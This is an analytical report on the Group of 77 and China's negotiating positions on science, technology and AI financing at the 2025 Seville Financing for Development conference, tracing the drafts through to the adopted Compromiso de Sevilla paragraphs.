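# The Group of 77 and China and technology at the 2025 Seville Financing for Development conference

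## The Group, the conference and how the text was negotiated

The Fourth International Conference on Financing for Development met in Seville, Spain, from 30 June to 3 July 2025. Governments there adopted the Compromiso de Sevilla (Sevilla Commitment), a 38-page political agreement on how to pay for development in poorer countries. Chapter II.G covers science, technology and innovation (STI), including artificial intelligence, and capacity-building. The Group of 77 and China (the Group) is the coalition through which developing countries negotiate jointly at the United Nations. It went into the talks wanting technology on easier terms and funding to accompany it.

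Most of the recorded argument was about debt, tax, aid and climate finance rather than technology. But the technology chapter was part of the same package, so it depended on whether governments could agree on the entire text.

### The Group of 77 and China

According to the Union of International Associations' *Group of 77 (G-77)*, the Group began on 15 June 1964, when 77 developing countries signed a joint declaration at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva. It has since grown to 134 members but has kept its original name.

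Sources differ on whether the figure of 134 includes China. China Daily's *Group of 77, China hand over presidency of UN coalition to Iraq* refers to 134 developing nations plus China. A year later, the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, used 134 for the Group and China together (China Daily, 2026). According to an encyclopedia article, *Group of 77* (2019), China takes part but does not consider itself a member, so the Group issues its statements in the name of "the Group of 77 and China".

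On either count, the Group makes up more than two thirds of the UN's 193 member states and could win most votes in the General Assembly by itself. This majority matters less in a negotiation about finance, because most of the large aid donors are outside the Group and the General Assembly cannot set their budgets.

The Group's chair coordinates the members' work and speaks for them. According to the Group of 77, the post rotates by region and is held for one year. The supreme decision-making body is an annual meeting of ministers. Iraq held the chair in 2025, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026) thanked it at the handover to Uruguay in *As Global Pillar of Multilateralism, Group of 77's Mission 'Urgent as Ever'*. Singapore spoke for the Group on the technology chapter in February 2025.

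Members of the Group can still speak for themselves when it has a joint position. Ambassador Ilana Seid (2025), in *Resumed Fourth Session of the Preparatory Committee for the Fourth International Conference*, said that the Alliance of Small Island States had negotiated "whether on its own or through the G77". The African Group, the least developed countries and China also took the floor separately, and sometimes they disagreed. *Summary report, 10–14 February 2025* (2025), from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), records several disagreements over the tax chapter. China wanted to delete the language on how much tax a country should raise relative to its GDP, while South Africa wanted to keep a 15% ratio. China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed global solidarity levies, which South Africa supported. The joint interventions that IISD recorded on the same chapter dealt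 with less contentious subjects, such as the shortage of administrative capacity in developing countries. A statement by the Group is probably best read as the positions that all its members can accept.

### Four conferences and a 4 trillion dollar gap

Seville was the fourth Financing for Development conference. At the first, in Monterrey, Mexico, in March 2002, governments agreed the Monterrey Consensus, whose six headings covered domestic resources, investment and other international resources, trade, financial cooperation, debt, and the coherence of the international monetary system. They reaffirmed it in Doha, Qatar, in late 2008, during the financial crisis. The third conference, in Addis Ababa in July 2015, produced the Addis Ababa Action Agenda, the financing framework for the 2030 Agenda and its 17 Sustainable Development Goals. Technology was not among Monterrey's headings, but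 the Addis agenda had a separate section on science, technology, innovation and capacity-building, from which the Seville chapter on technology developed.

The United Nations' *Sevilla Commitment* (2025) builds on Addis and upholds the commitments of Monterrey and Doha in its opening paragraph. This gave negotiators ten to twenty years of earlier wording to draw on, which the Group did constantly.

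The central figure in the talks was the financing gap, the estimated shortfall in the money developing countries need to reach the Sustainable Development Goals. Governments put it at 4 trillion dollars a year in the Compromiso. In its statement of 10 February, the Group of 77 (2025) had asked for an "outright reference" to a slightly larger figure, 4.3 trillion, and for a reaffirmed goal of 500 billion dollars a year in international public finance. Neither estimate of the gap commits a government to paying any part of it.

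### From the elements paper to the June draft

In April 2024 the General Assembly set the dates of the conference and left the text to a preparatory committee open to all member states. At its first session, in Addis Ababa that July, the committee chose the ambassadors of Mexico, Nepal, Norway and Zambia as co-facilitators to write and revise the drafts.

The negotiations began with an elements paper, a list of topics and possible proposals written before the formal text. Down To Earth's *FFD4 Seville* (2025) reports nearly 300 stakeholder contributions to it. Delegations discussed the paper in New York from 3 to 6 December 2024. On 17 January 2025 the co-facilitators circulated the first full text, called the "zero draft" because no government had yet agreed to anything in it. It ran to 29 pages, according to IISD (2025).

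The committee read through the zero draft from 10 to 14 February. The Group commented on the opening section paragraph by paragraph. In paragraph 5, it asked the co-facilitators to strike "all sources" of finance and to put more weight on providing money than on mobilising it. In paragraph 6, it wanted to replace "shared responsibility" with "common but differentiated responsibility", a phrase from Principle 7 of the 1992 Rio Declaration that the Group uses to argue that developed countries owe more. In paragraph 8, it said it could not accept the omission of the right to development, which governments had recognised at Addis.

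The United States had reservations about the entire draft that week. Its delegates asked for something shorter and opposed all references to gender.

The first draft, 28 pages long, followed on 10 March. IISD (2025) lists a round of talks from 24 March to 4 April, then "informal informals", which are small meetings without an official record. At this stage, delegations negotiated the wording line by line. Only states could attend, and civil society groups complained about this at the time. The public evidence for those weeks therefore consists mostly of the successive drafts and what delegations chose to publish. The committee's open session on 30 April and 1 May adds little, since delegates there exchanged views with panellists and did no line-by-line work, according to IISD's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

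### Breaking silence

On 12 June the co-facilitators sent out what they hoped was the final draft under a silence procedure. If no government objects to a text by the deadline, all are considered to have agreed to it. A government that objects "breaks silence". The United States (2025) explained the meaning in a note on a different UN declaration later that year, saying it had broken silence, "conveying that consensus has not been reached".

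States broke the silence procedure in June. Bodo Ellmers, writing for the advocacy group Global Policy Forum, reports in *Last-minute deletions on the final stretch to the Fourth International Conference* that they objected to nearly every paragraph, including 24 of the 25 in the introduction. Because the introduction has no operational consequences, he concludes that some states wanted to derail the process.

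That may be right in some cases, but it can't be the whole explanation, because several governments had real disputes over those paragraphs. After voting for the text, the European Union formally dissociated itself from paragraph 16, on climate, because the paragraph mentions common but differentiated responsibilities without the qualifications of the Paris Agreement.

The co-facilitators responded to the objections by changing a few operational paragraphs, and Ellmers judges that these changes weakened the document. They deleted the entire paragraph on phasing out fossil fuel subsidies. On 16 June they told member states that the text was ready.

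### The United States leaves

The committee met on 17 June to approve the text. Jonathan Shrier, the acting US representative to the UN's Economic and Social Council, announced that his country was withdrawing from the preparations and would not go to Seville.

*U.S. skips global UN Financing for Development conference* (Wilson and Lederer, 2025) reports that Shrier said the text "crosses many of our red lines". These mainly concerned who governs international finance. The United States objected to interference in the running of bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), to a UN role in sovereign debt, and to a tripling of lending by the multilateral development banks. It also rejected the language on a UN tax convention. Shrier added that the proposals on trade and innovation did not fit US policy, an objection that relates to the technology chapter.

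The United States had also wanted a "concise outcome document" rather than one that created "duplicative new structures", Shrier said in remarks quoted in BSS's *US to skip UN development financing conference* (2025). He had a point about length, since the text had grown from 29 pages to 38. But a shorter draft would hardly have been enough, because Shrier added that Washington would no longer reaffirm the 2030 Agenda "as a matter of course". Eleven months earlier, under the previous administration, the United States' *General Statement for the 1st Preparatory Committee Meeting* (2024) had committed the country to the goals of that agenda and called the Addis agreement as relevant as ever.

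The United States' withdrawal made the agreement possible. Consensus at the UN means that no delegation in the room formally objects. Delegations can openly dislike a text and still let it through, but a single objection can stop it. After the United States left, the others approved the document the same afternoon. Ellmers (2025), in *A digest of key elements of the UN's new global financing framework*, says outright that the walkout made consensus possible, and Lynch (2025), in *US abandons Financing for Development conference*, describes the effect in much the same way.

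The remaining governments approved the draft as it stood and did not take the opportunity to restore what they had cut. The text kept the concessions of the previous days, regardless of which government they had been meant for.

### Adoption in Seville and the vote in New York

The text was settled before the Seville conference opened, whereas delegates at Doha and Addis Ababa had still been arguing over it during the conference. Heads of state and government adopted the Compromiso by consensus and without changes on the opening day, 30 June. Around 50 of them attended, along with more than 200 ministers, according to the UN Secretary-General's report, *Follow-up to and implementation of the outcomes of the International Conferences* (2025).

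The text then went to the General Assembly for endorsement. On 25 August the United States delegate asked for a recorded vote, calling the new mechanisms costly and duplicative. Governments had adopted the Compromiso by consensus in Seville, but the Assembly adopted resolution 79/323, which endorses it, by 158 votes to 2, with 1 abstention. The vote is also the best evidence that the United States' walkout in June had made consensus possible, since the same text could not pass by consensus once the United States was participating again.

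Iraq spoke for the Group that day. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript, which is automatically generated and rough in places, Iraq's delegate welcomed the 4 trillion dollar figure, the Rio principle and the right to development, all of which the Group had raised in February. The delegate regretted the loss of the Addis phrase about leaving "no country or person behind", which the Group had also asked for.

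### What the Compromiso binds governments to

The Compromiso is a political agreement, not a treaty. No parliament has to ratify it, and a government that ignores it faces no court or penalty. Belarus stressed on 25 August that the document is not legally binding, which others already accepted.

Governments can weaken even their political commitment by dissociating themselves from a paragraph, which means stating for the record that they do not accept it while letting the rest stand. The EU and Türkiye had both voted yes, but the EU dissociated itself from paragraph 50, on a UN debt process, as well as paragraph 16, and Türkiye dissociated itself from paragraph 28, on registers of who really owns companies.

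Governments fought for months over such a text partly because its wording gets reused in later negotiations. Diplomats call wording that governments have already accepted "agreed language", and repeating it is much easier than winning new wording. Most of the Group's February requests relied on agreed language from Addis. The United Kingdom had this reuse in mind when it declared that certain paragraphs on climate finance and technology transfer set no precedent for other forums. Another reason is the yearly review at the FfD Forum, a meeting under the Economic and Social Council, where governments can ask each other what became of a promise.

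How much governments can later be asked about depends on the verb in each provision. With "we will" or "we commit to", they commit to act themselves. With "we support" and "we encourage", they approve of something that others may do. "We call for" urges action, often without settling who pays. "We invite" is the polite form for institutions that the UN cannot instruct, so governments invite the IMF's governors to consider changing its voting shares. Requests to the Secretary-General create work that UN staff have to do. The secretariat told the Assembly that a handful of such requests in the Compromiso would cost 1.9 to 2.1 million dollars in 2026 and somewhat more each year after that. It had not yet priced several other items.

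Negotiators move down this scale when they need a deal. In the last days before 17 June, Ellmers found, "we support" became "we encourage support" in the passage on the UN tax convention, and a promise to undertake reform of investment disputes became support for "efforts to reform". Negotiators can also narrow what a commitment covers. Governments still call on the IMF to design a "playbook" for special drawing rights, the reserve asset it issues to its members, but they dropped the lines setting out what the playbook should do.

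The Compromiso's qualifiers are easy to miss. Wilson and Lederer wrote that it calls for a tripling of development bank lending. Ellmers, whose summary is closer to the text, wrote that governments would increase the banks' lending capacity "with the view to potentially tripling it".

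## What the Group asked for on technology and how other governments answered

The Group set out its position on technology in three documents: a list of initial inputs, a statement to the preparatory committee on 14 February 2025, and another on 30 April. It asked for a new multilateral fund, easier access to technology, and training for officials and workers. AI was a small part of these requests at first. By April, the Group no longer mentioned the fund, and money for AI capacity was its clearest remaining financial request.

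In the February debate, the developed countries argued mostly about the conditions on technology transfer.

### Fourteen points and two statements

The G77 and China's initial inputs to the elements paper are undated, but they must be older than the February statement, in which the Group refers to them. They contain 14 points on STI. Most concern general conditions, such as research cooperation, the digital skills of public officials, the loss of trained people to richer countries, and anti-competitive behaviour.

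Three of the points mention AI. In point 8 the Group worried about its effect on jobs and wanted technology that complements workers rather than replacing them. In point 12 it asked for lower barriers to adopting "frontier technologies" such as AI, by encouraging countries and regions to develop their own. In point 13 it asked governments to "recognise the importance of financing" for digital technologies, including AI, which would not oblige anyone to provide the money. The Group's request for money, the fund, is in point 14.

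Technology ranked low among the Group's wider concerns. Speaking for the Group on 3 December 2024, Uganda listed 18 urgent actions in *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024). One was more investment in several areas, including innovation and technology. Another mentioned technology transfer at the end of a passage on trade. The list did not include AI or the fund.

Singapore delivered the February statement, *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2025). The Group called the technology chapter of the zero draft "forward-looking" but too vague, and said it was unclear what the promised capacity-building would entail. It wanted the text to cover the digital skills of officials, retraining for workers, open science and local innovation. It also wanted more on entrepreneurship, which it found mentioned only twice in the document. The Group brought up AI once, to object to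 a paragraph on financial technology. It did not comment on the paragraph about AI capacity, even though that paragraph already included a promise of money. At the end it repeated its call for the fund.

The co-facilitators then revised the text and told member states in March that they had "made every possible effort" to capture the comments they had received, according to IISD's *First Draft of FfD4 Outcome Available* (2025). A round of line-by-line talks followed. Iraq's 30 April speech for the Group, *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), included a long passage on AI with two demands. The Group said developing countries needed "adequate financing and enabling environments" to build AI capacities and adopt the technology. It also said they needed a stronger voice in AI governance, because they were sometimes excluded from the discussions that set the norms.

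Speaking for the Group, Iraq proposed using two existing meetings to "crowd in" money for technology projects, which means attracting other investors, often private ones. The meetings were the FfD Forum and the SDG Investment Fair, where governments present projects to investors. Iraq did not mention the multilateral fund. At least in public, the Group had gone from asking for a new public fund in February to asking for investment through these meetings. But this was a short statement for a panel discussion, and the Group may well have kept pressing for the fund in the closed talks.

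### The multilateral technology fund

The Group described its fund in a single sentence that was almost the same in both documents. The fund would "stimulate innovation and cooperation", support shared global research, and help spread technology and good practice, for example through "joint innovation challenges". It would enable developing countries to benefit from new and emerging technologies in general, so AI was only one possible use.

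The Group did not say how large the fund should be, who should pay into it or which institution would run it. It also did not say whether the fund would make grants or loans, or which countries could draw on it. It left open how the fund would relate to the UN's existing Technology Facilitation Mechanism, which brings governments, scientists and companies together around the Sustainable Development Goals, and to the UN's Technology Bank for the least developed countries. The Group had separately asked for more money for both. Some of this vagueness may have helped the Group, since naming donors would have raised the question of what its own richer members should contribute.

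In the automatic transcript of the 14 February debate published by the United Nations (2025), no government that spoke after Singapore commented on the fund. The only recorded support came from the least developed countries, Indonesia, Jamaica and several others, which aligned themselves with the Group's statement as a whole. Jamaica also asked for a section on financing mechanisms for research, and Saudi Arabia asked for dedicated financing for research, innovation and digital infrastructure, but neither connected its request to the fund.

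The closest thing to a reply came in comments on paragraph 59(e) of the zero draft, under which governments would "facilitate access to STI funds". The United States asked what "STI funds" were, and the United Kingdom preferred to focus on access to projects and policy "rather than just funds". Neither was commenting on the Group's proposal, but their remarks suggest how they might have received it.

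Donors were similarly wary of an online university for the least developed countries, which the zero draft urged governments to put into operation. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom asked for more information before they would support it. Brazil wanted to keep the university in the text but pointed out that it would need financing.

The co-facilitators had left the fund out of the zero draft, which probably explains the donors' silence better than hidden agreement or hostility does. Donors had no need to argue against something that was not in the text. The Group had to get the fund added, but gave it only one sentence at the end of a statement.

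The Group and the European Union were fairly close on funding for the existing technology bodies. In its written edits to the United Nations' *Zero Draft* (2025), the European Union inserted the word "voluntary" before the resources promised to the Technology Facilitation Mechanism and the Technology Bank. The Group's initial inputs had also asked only for voluntary funding. Brazil complained in the debate that the Mechanism received very little of it.

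### Technology transfer

Technology transfer means passing on the ability to make or adapt something, through patents, designs or know-how, rather than just selling the finished product. In paragraph 59(c) of the zero draft, governments would acknowledge that intellectual property regimes and "TRIPS flexibilities" both contribute to innovation and sustainable development, and would commit to "promote and encourage further agreements on technology transfer". TRIPS is the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and its flexibilities are the exceptions it allows. For instance, a government can license a patented medicine to another manufacturer without the owner's consent.

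The second sentence had no conditions, and the developed countries wanted to add one. The European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia all asked for the words "voluntary and mutually agreed terms" or an equivalent. Canada saw the sentence as a new substantive obligation. Japan noted that private companies own most of the patents and trade secrets involved, so a government could not simply promise to hand them over.

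The European Union made the fullest case. Its delegate said they had never heard anyone argue that the UN should condone governments forcing companies to give up their technology, and that no one had denied that a company could reasonably set terms, such as which markets the recipient may enter or whether it may resell the technology. The delegate argued that if everyone agreed on this, writing it down should not be a problem.

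Kiribati, speaking for the least developed countries, wanted "clear targets on technology transfer, moving beyond mere knowledge sharing". It referred to Article 66.2 of TRIPS, which requires developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. Iran went further and wanted future agreements to offer developing countries "preferential access to technologies". It also asked the committee to address sanctions that restrict access to research materials and equipment.

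The least developed countries and the European Union were closer than this suggests. Article 66.2 requires governments to offer incentives, but companies can decline them. A target for those incentives, such as a sum of money or a number of supported projects, would therefore satisfy the European Union's condition. The European Union had a good argument against coercion, but the least developed countries wanted governments to do more to make voluntary transfers happen. Iran's demand is harder to reconcile with mutually agreed terms, because someone has to bear the cost of the preference.

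Brazil, a member of the Group, came closest to making this point. Its delegate complained that governments pay "lip service" to technology transfer, always "with the usual caveat", and then do very little about it. Brazil accepted that transfers should take place on voluntary and agreed terms, but said "it has to happen".

Japan also objected to the first sentence. Its delegate said that governments have no common understanding of what "TRIPS flexibilities" are or how they help innovation, so the text should not list them alongside intellectual property regimes. Japan wanted the wording of the WTO's 2001 Doha Declaration on public health, which refers to the flexibility that TRIPS itself provides. The difference is small, but the Doha wording ties the exceptions to what is already in the agreement. By contrast, the Group's initial inputs had referred to "exploring further potential flexibilities".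 The United Kingdom also asked what "TRIPS flexibilities" covered, while Brazil wanted to keep the phrase.

Japan also complained that the text treated intellectual property as a barrier to innovation. This complaint is less convincing, because under the sentence in 59(c), governments would have credited intellectual property regimes with contributing to innovation.

The developed countries had an advantage on the wording because the Group would have had to argue against language that governments had accepted only months before in the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. The European Union wanted to stay close to the Compact. Armenia, which was not speaking for either side, proposed a paragraph on transferring digital technologies "on mutually agreed terms" and said this matched commitments in the Compact.

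### Financial technology and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

In paragraph 61(d) of the zero draft, the co-facilitators suggested that governments consider using the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss how to regulate financial technology (fintech), which includes services such as mobile payments and lending through apps. The Dialogue might also explore principles for using AI in fintech. The Global Digital Compact had called for this Dialogue, but in February 2025 governments were still negotiating what it would do.

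Few delegations supported the idea, and those that objected gave different reasons. The G77 and China called it a "misplaced conflation" and saw no need to examine fintech so narrowly through AI. The Group preferred a broader discussion of new technologies, their effect on financing for development, and the rules needed to manage their risks. The European Union agreed that the paragraph should be deleted, because it did not want the AI Dialogue to cover fintech. Australia and Iran did not want to pre-empt the separate negotiations on the Dialogue's mandate, and Russia considered any reference to it premature.

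India wanted to keep the discussion but move it to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative with a much smaller membership than the UN. This would have been awkward for Russia, which asked in connection with the AI paragraph for "universal platforms open for all participants". It would also have been awkward for the many Group members outside the Partnership, since the Group later complained, in April, that others left developing countries out of such discussions. Peru was the only government that tried to expand the paragraph, by adding ethical principles on data protection, fairness in algorithms and digital fraud.

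This was the easiest of the three disputes to resolve, because no government would have lost anything if the paragraph were deleted. By April the Group had proposed an alternative, which was for the existing FfD Forum, open to all UN members, to consider the links between AI, fintech and development.

### "Adequate financing" for AI

Under paragraph 59(f) of the zero draft, governments would have promised to promote equitable access to AI. They would also have promised to "ensure adequate financing" for three purposes: building up countries' capacity to adopt AI, writing rules that favour "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems", and bringing developing countries into the global AI dialogue. The paragraph used the strong "we will" wording, but "we" referred to all governments collectively, so no particular government would have been responsible for the financing.

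Australia's delegate supported equitable access to AI but wanted "further clarity on reference to adequate financing, as this amount is unclear". No other delegation offered a figure or a definition. Most comments on the paragraph concerned what kind of AI governments should promote or which forum they should discuss it in.

| Delegation | Changes requested to the AI paragraph |
| --- | --- |
| Australia | Clarify "adequate financing"; refer to an "international" rather than a "global" AI dialogue |
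| China | Describe AI systems as "inclusive and open"; stress that they should benefit all |
| European Union | Add "human-centric" AI and respect for intellectual property rights; refer to the Global Digital Compact |
| International Telecommunication Union | Extend the financing to infrastructure for AI |
| Russia | Use wording from General Assembly resolutions, covering the design and development of AI as well as access |
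| United Kingdom | Focus on projects and policy "rather than just funds"; involve developing countries in all aspects of AI |

The request by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, would have affected the cost most. None of the three purposes in the zero draft clearly included data centres or the electricity to run them, which cost much more than training people, writing rules and attending meetings.

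The phrase "adequate financing" was in the text by 17 January, and Australia asked about it in February, so the Group cannot have introduced it with its April statement. The idea has several possible sources. Point 13 of the Group's initial inputs linked AI with financing, but did not use the word "adequate" or include a commitment. The previous October, UNCTAD (2024), the UN's trade and development body, had proposed a commitment to equitable access to advanced technologies, supported by "funding mechanisms". In the same month, India (2024) wrote that countries could benefit from AI if they managed its risks, and asked for technology transfer from developed countries.

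None of these documents contains the exact phrase in 59(f). According to IISD's *Second PrepComm Exchanges Views on Elements for FfD4 Outcome Document*, UN agencies and international financial institutions contributed to the elements paper, as did governments. Any of them could have supplied the wording, or the co-facilitators could have written it themselves, and the public record does not show which. It does show that in April the Group was supporting language already under negotiation rather than proposing a new demand.

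The phrase also met little open opposition. The European Union's written edits added words around "adequate financing" but kept the phrase, as did China's edits to the *Zero Draft* (2025). This may be because the phrase was so vague that a donor could accept it without knowing what it would owe, and a developing country could later argue that whatever arrived was inadequate.

In April the Group proposed wording slightly different from that in the zero draft. It referred to financing for developing countries "to build AI capacities and adopt artificial intelligence", which could cover computing power and domestic models as well as training. Like the co-facilitators, the Group did not say who would pay.

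### Differences inside the Group

China and the rest of the Group differed over digital public infrastructure, the shared systems, such as those for identification and payments, on which other digital services depend. The Group welcomed the attention to these systems in February, and in April it encouraged countries to adopt them and scale them up. India promoted them as a way to widen access to finance. In its written edits, China replaced "public infrastructure" with "digital connectivity" in several places. Its delegate explained in the debate that the text should not emphasise investment in public infrastructure alone. China also wanted the text to respect national circumstances when governments include such investment in their financing plans.

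China's changes on AI were milder. It added the slogan "AI for good for all" and a sentence on a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented approach" to the AI paragraph. It did not ask for more money or say who should provide it.

Saudi Arabia asked the co-facilitators to avoid broad commitments on intellectual property that go beyond existing agreements, and to encourage technical assistance and "voluntary cooperation" instead. This position was closer to Japan's than to the Group's own inputs. But in the same statement Saudi Arabia also called for more cooperation on technology transfer and better access to cutting-edge technologies, so it objected to new legal commitments rather than to technology transfer itself.

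Palau, speaking for the Alliance of Small Island States, proposed language on renewable energy, marine technologies and national plans for digitalisation. The Alliance also wanted support for digital services that would help small and remote countries to trade. It did not mention AI.

The least developed countries acknowledged the growing impact of AI but said that their "primary challenge remains the lack of basic digital infrastructure". Many of them lack reliable electricity, internet connections, research facilities and trained people, and they asked for financing to address these shortages. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.6 billion people were still offline. In the February version of the AI paragraph, governments would have promised money for AI skills, rules and participation, but not for the electricity and internet connections needed to make them useful.

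## What the adopted technology and AI paragraphs say

In the adopted text, governments responded to the least developed countries' point about basic infrastructure, but separately from the promise of money for AI. The technology chapter (II.G in the United Nations version of the Compromiso) covers what a country needs for AI in a dozen provisions that vary widely in strength.

The adopted text on technology and AI has four numbered paragraphs. In paragraph 58, governments describe the problem and attribute it partly to "limited international support combined with inefficient allocation of funding". Donors and recipients could both accept this wording, since the first half is a criticism of donors and the second half could apply to anyone. Paragraphs 59 to 61 contain 30 lettered provisions. The 17 in paragraph 59 cover national innovation policy, technology transfer, financing and international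 cooperation. Paragraph 60 has four on internet connections and digital infrastructure, and paragraph 61 has nine on digital financial services.

Five of the technology chapter's 30 paragraphs mention AI: 59(i) on investment, 59(k) on AI capacity, 59(p) on data, and 61(e) and 61(f) on finance. AI appears only once outside the chapter, in paragraph 27(l) on tax administration.

The technology chapter was probably one of the easier ones to negotiate. The G77 and China said on 30 April that informal consultations had shown "similar views across many delegations", and none of the last-minute changes that Ellmers listed in June were in this chapter. Negotiators therefore probably made most of the changes to the technology wording since January during the closed talks in the spring.

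### Paragraph 59(k), clause by clause

The AI paragraph has three sentences, and the commitments get weaker from one to the next.

The first sentence begins with a promise to "promote equitable and inclusive access to and development of artificial intelligence". In January the co-facilitators had proposed only equitable access. Russia had asked for wording on development, and by including it governments accept that developing countries may want to build AI as well as buy it. However, a promise to "promote" access and development commits governments to little.

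In paragraph 59(k), governments promise to "ensure the mobilization of adequate financing" to support developing countries in building AI capacities and adopting safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems. The zero draft had "ensure adequate financing", and adding "the mobilization of" changed who might pay. A government provides money by spending from its own budget and mobilises it by getting others to invest, including development banks and private companies. A donor could now claim to have kept the promise by guaranteeing a loan for a commercial data centre. Governments promise to "provide and mobilize" finance in paragraph 6 and call for both "provision and mobilization" in 41(b), on climate, but in 59(k) they promise only to mobilise. The Group had asked in February for more emphasis on providing money, at least in the opening section, but this change shifted the emphasis towards mobilising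 it.

The purposes of the money also changed, with gains and losses for the Group. "Building artificial intelligence capacities" is broader than the zero draft's capacity-building for AI adoption, and could include computing power and domestic models. But in January the financing was also meant for writing AI rules and for developing countries' participation in the global AI dialogue, and it no longer covers either. Safety is now a quality of the systems that developing countries adopt, and participation has moved to the second sentence, which has no financing attached.

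At the end of the first sentence, governments agree to "support the development of an enabling environment at all levels", meaning the laws, institutions and policies that make investment in AI worthwhile. The Group's April statement had asked that "adequate financing and enabling environments at all levels are ensured". The Group wanted governments to ensure both, but they agreed to ensure the mobilisation of financing and to support the development of an enabling environment.

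In the second sentence, governments "recognize the need for inclusive and meaningful participation" of developing countries in international AI forums, particularly on governance. They thereby accept the Group's complaint that developing countries were sometimes left out, but the sentence gives those countries no seat, vote or travel funding. It also names no forum, which addresses Australia's objection to the phrase "global AI dialogue".

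The third sentence only obliges governments to take national priorities and strategies "into consideration", along with other agreements, including the AI principles and objectives of the Global Digital Compact. The European Union had asked for the reference to the Compact, but it did not get "human-centric" AI or a mention of intellectual property into this paragraph. China's slogan "AI for good for all" is also missing, although governments say in paragraph 58 that the development of emerging technologies should be "good for all".

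Paragraph 59(k) does not specify an amount, a payer, a deadline, an indicator or an institution to handle the money. It also gives no priority to the poorest countries, so a middle-income country with its own data centres has the same claim as a country without reliable electricity. Australia asked in February what "adequate" meant, but governments never answered.

The governments chose to be more precise in other paragraphs. In 27(n), on help with collecting taxes, they call on development partners to "collectively at least double this support to developing countries by 2030". "Call upon" is weaker than "will ensure", but the provision specifies who should pay, a deadline and an amount that someone can check. In 45(f), they expect trade-related aid to the least developed countries to double by 2031 from its 2018 level.

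Governments had some reason to leave the number out. They could base targets for tax assistance and trade-related aid on years of spending, but they had no comparable record for AI capacity. A figure chosen in the last weeks of the negotiation might have been too low and hard to revise later. These reasons don't explain why 59(k) also lacks a process for arriving at a figure. On sovereign borrowing, in 48(a), governments asked the Secretary-General to convene a working group and set dates for its reports.

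### Infrastructure, research and data

Funding for physical AI infrastructure comes up in paragraph 59(i) rather than in the AI paragraph, where the International Telecommunication Union had wanted it. Governments "call for increased investment in digital infrastructure, research centres and innovation hubs", particularly in fields such as AI, but don't say who should invest. This investment could include data centres, but governments are not obliged to finance any.

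Paragraph 59(j) is clearer about where money might come from. Governments call for international organisations and development partners to "enhance financing and capacity support" for STI projects. They also invite public development banks to back innovation through risk-sharing instruments and public venture capital funds. The provision does not mention AI, but AI projects would qualify. Much of this money would be investment rather than aid, since venture funds are meant to earn a return and loans must be repaid. "Public development banks" can include developing countries' own national development banks, so the invitation is partly addressed to the countries that need the money.

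Paragraph 60 may matter more than 59(k) for the poorest countries. Paragraph 60(b) contains what is probably the chapter's strongest sentence, "We will close the connectivity gap". Governments set no date and name no source of money, but the goal is clear, and anyone can later check whether people are still offline. In 60(a), they support financing plans for digital infrastructure and commit to provide "technical support", which means advice rather than construction money. The phrase "digital infrastructure, including digital public infrastructure" is broad enough to meet China's concern that the text would emphasise public infrastructure alone.

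In paragraph 60(d), governments invite countries to bring projects on digital public infrastructure and digital public goods, such as open-source software, to the SDG Investment Fair. In April, the Group had proposed using the Fair. It had also said that discussion should go beyond "rhetorically extolling the benefits" of technology, but an invitation to present projects does little to ensure that.

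The provisions on electricity are outside the technology chapter. In paragraph 33(f), governments say they will do more to help developing countries attract energy investment, and in 44(a) they urge development banks to invest more in "trade-related infrastructure", including power grids and core digital infrastructure. A country planning for AI would have to combine these provisions itself, because governments did not connect them to 59(k).

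Paragraph 59(p) covers data, another part of AI capacity. In it, governments recognise that fair and interoperable data governance would help developing countries benefit from AI models. They promise to "fully implement the relevant commitment" in the Pact for the Future, the 2024 UN agreement to which the Global Digital Compact is annexed. "Fully implement" is strong wording for a UN text, but governments had already made the commitment, so 59(p) adds little.

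The two institutions that the Group wanted to strengthen did better. In 59(n), governments promise "adequate resources" to both the Technology Bank and the Technology Facilitation Mechanism. In the next sentence they invite member states, foundations and companies to make voluntary contributions to the Technology Bank, but not to the Mechanism, which Brazil had described as badly short of money.

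Ellmers's digest of the relatively concrete commitments in the Compromiso includes only two provisions from chapter II.G, 59(n) and the study of obstacles in 59(q), and leaves out 59(k). He called his selection subjective and warned that many of the items he chose were "not really concrete" either. Choosing these two is still reasonable, because one can at least identify the bodies that should receive the resources or do the work.

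### AI in finance and tax offices

The adopted text drops the zero draft's suggestion to discuss fintech in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under paragraph 61(e), governments will instead use the FfD Forum "and other relevant processes" for dialogues on the links between AI and fintech. This gave the Group the venue it had supported in April, although "other relevant processes" is broad enough to allow governments to discuss fintech in the Global Dialogue later.

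The Group did not get the general discussion of new technologies it had preferred in February, because paragraph 61(e) still pairs AI with fintech. Paragraph 61(d) includes the broader exchange on regulation, but limits it to digital financial services.

In paragraph 61(f), governments commit to promote emerging technologies such as AI in financial services, provided these follow "responsible principles protecting human rights". They don't list the principles or adopt the ones Peru proposed in February. The paragraph therefore gives lenders no test for whether the AI they use to decide who gets a loan is fair.

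Paragraph 27(l), on tax administration, has received less attention but may be easier to enforce politically. In it, governments commit to enhance support for modernising revenue administration in developing countries, including the "use of artificial intelligence". This support would probably count towards the target in 27(n) of doubling tax support by 2030. If so, AI for collecting taxes has a clearer financial target than AI capacity in general.

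### The compromise on technology transfer

The adopted text omits the sentence that had caused most of the argument in February, which committed governments to "promote and encourage further agreements on technology transfer". Paragraph 59(d) also omits the condition that the developed countries wanted to attach, "voluntary and mutually agreed terms", because they no longer needed it once the commitment was gone.

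Paragraph 59(d) now begins by recognising the contribution of intellectual property regimes, such as TRIPS, to innovation and sustainable development. "TRIPS flexibilities" are no longer mentioned anywhere in the document, as Japan wanted. This does not affect anyone's legal rights, since the exceptions are still part of TRIPS, but the Group lost political support for using them more and for its request to explore new ones.

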